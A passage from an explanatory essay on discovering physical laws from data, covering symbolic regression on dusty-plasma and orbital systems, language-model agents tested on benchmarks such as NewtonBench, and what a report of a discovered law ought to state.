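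One of the accepted laws also looks false. For two masses on springs between two walls, the paper gives the example of a logarithmic function of the total momentum. The walls push and pull on the masses, so their total momentum rises and falls, and a quantity that varies with it can't be conserved. The program did much better on the Hénon–Heiles system, a simple model of a star's motion in a galaxy, where it recovered the exact energy formula from a library of polynomials that contained it.

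### Agents that choose their own experiments

A dusty-plasma model can learn only from the motions in its recordings. A language-model agent, a large language model that can use tools over many steps, can propose a law, run an experiment and revise the law. Testing such agents on real physics is awkward because their training data already includes the textbook formulas.

LLM-SRBench, a 2025 benchmark by Shojaee and colleagues, is designed to prevent models from recalling known laws. It has 111 problems that rewrite known laws in unfamiliar forms and 128 that use synthetic equations. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) point out in *NewtonBench* that a model may still recognise a rewritten law and recall the original, and that synthetic equations may not resemble anything in nature. Both sets of problems also supply a fixed table of data, so the model never has to decide what to measure.

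NewtonBench alters real laws instead. For example, it might replace an inverse-square force with an inverse-cube one and adjust the units of the constant to match. Zheng and colleagues made 108 altered laws from 12 familiar ones, with between one and about six changes each. The agent sets the inputs of a simulated experiment and receives the outputs. Each altered law appears in three versions, which makes 324 tasks. In the easiest version, the output is the quantity in the law, such as a force. In the other two, the agent receives only the consequences of that quantity, such as the motion of an object, and has to work backwards using other laws it is given.

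An agent can't succeed by submitting the textbook formula, but if it knows the formula, it can start there and try changes. This would not help with an unfamiliar system like the dusty plasma. The main score also ignores the values of constants, because they are hard to measure precisely. A formula with the right structure and a badly wrong constant therefore counts as correct, although its forecasts could be as poor as those of a pendulum model with the wrong length.

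In 2025 the best of 11 models, GPT-5, found 76% of the laws overall and 40% of the hardest laws in the most complex experiments, though these scores are now out of date. Adding very slight noise to the measurements lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, by 12–16%. Letting agents run code helped weak models but slightly hurt strong ones. GPT-5-mini used most of its code to fit functions, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models settled too early on a formula that fitted well enough.

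*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, late 2026) reports similar trouble with weighing evidence in the failures of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on NewtonBench. The most common failure was a claim that the agent's own data did not support. In roughly a quarter of the failures, the agent noticed conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis.

They then made agents record every hypothesis, rerun each one against all the experiments so far, and review the whole record before submitting an answer. With three current models (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Gemini-3.7-Flash and the 30-billion-parameter Muse-Glimmer), this raised accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9% relative to the best alternative method, which is like going from 50% to 60%. This shows that part of the difficulty is keeping track of hypotheses and tests, which is easier to fix than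 a lack of ideas. The results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do, since none of them were tested.

Choosing between candidate equations is harder when the true law is unknown. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tests agents on real scientific problems and on altered versions of published formulas, and judges their laws by scientific validity as well as fit. The agents did not consistently select the best law they had proposed. In *EurekaBench* (2026), the strongest agents' mechanisms predicted about as well as those of human scientists but scored much lower for scientific insight, for example into what a mechanism implies for a larger fusion reactor.

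Two other studies use tests that are closer to the situation of a scientist who doesn't know the law. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) scores the agent's forecasts for experimental conditions it has not seen, instead of checking whether its formula matches the true one. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) keeps one law fixed and changes only what the agent can observe, so that the data can identify the law in one version and provably can't in the other. This distinguishes an agent that lacks good ideas from one that lacks the necessary data. In the second version, a confident formula would be a failure even if it happened to be right.

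### What a readable formula adds

A neural network and a formula may predict equally well, but a reader can see from the formula where it must fail, without running an experiment. For example, the screened-force formula for dust particles approaches A/ρ², the ordinary repulsion between charges, at short distances and zero at long distances. When A is positive, the force is never negative, so the formula can't describe the attraction that researchers found using the network between particles at different heights. The formulas extracted from the orbit transformer were just as easy to dismiss, since several left out distance altogether.

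A short formula can still be a local fit, as the five-term pendulum polynomial was. Power laws are especially easy to mistake for one another. Suppose one law makes charge proportional to mass to the power 0.5 and another to mass to the power 0.74. If the masses in an experiment differ by only 10%, the two laws disagree by about 2%, so both would appear to fit very well. If the masses differ by a factor of four, the laws disagree by about 39%. Choosing between them requires a wider range of masses, because the formulas are equally simple and a preference for short ones doesn't help.

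### What to report with a discovered law

A report of a discovered law should therefore state the range of conditions behind it. *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, an early conference abstract from the dusty-plasma team of Yu, Burton and colleagues, reported a "new scaling law" with a single power of 0.74. Later fits gave powers from 0.30 to 0.80, which shows that the power means little without the gas pressure. Height matters too, because the particles' charge changes with height and the later fits all used the same height.

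The report should also name the rival laws that the data exclude, and by how much. For two particles whose masses differ by a factor of 2.6, the simplest theory predicts charges that differ by a factor of 1.4, while a power law with an exponent of 0.74 predicts a factor of 2.0. Measurements accurate to 10% could distinguish these predictions but could not exclude every other relation between charge and mass, so the report should say which plausible ones remain. For the trend with pressure, three pressures are too few to distinguish a steady rise from one that levels off.

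Finally, the report should include a prediction for conditions outside the data, with a margin of error, before anyone measures the result. The dusty-plasma experiments used pressures from 0.75 to 1.2 pascals, and the researchers say their setup works between 0.5 and 1.5. They could extend the fitted trend to 1.5 pascals, publish the power it predicts there, and then measure it. If the prediction failed, the fitted relation might still be useful between 0.75 and 1.2 pascals, but nobody should call it a general law of dusty plasmas.
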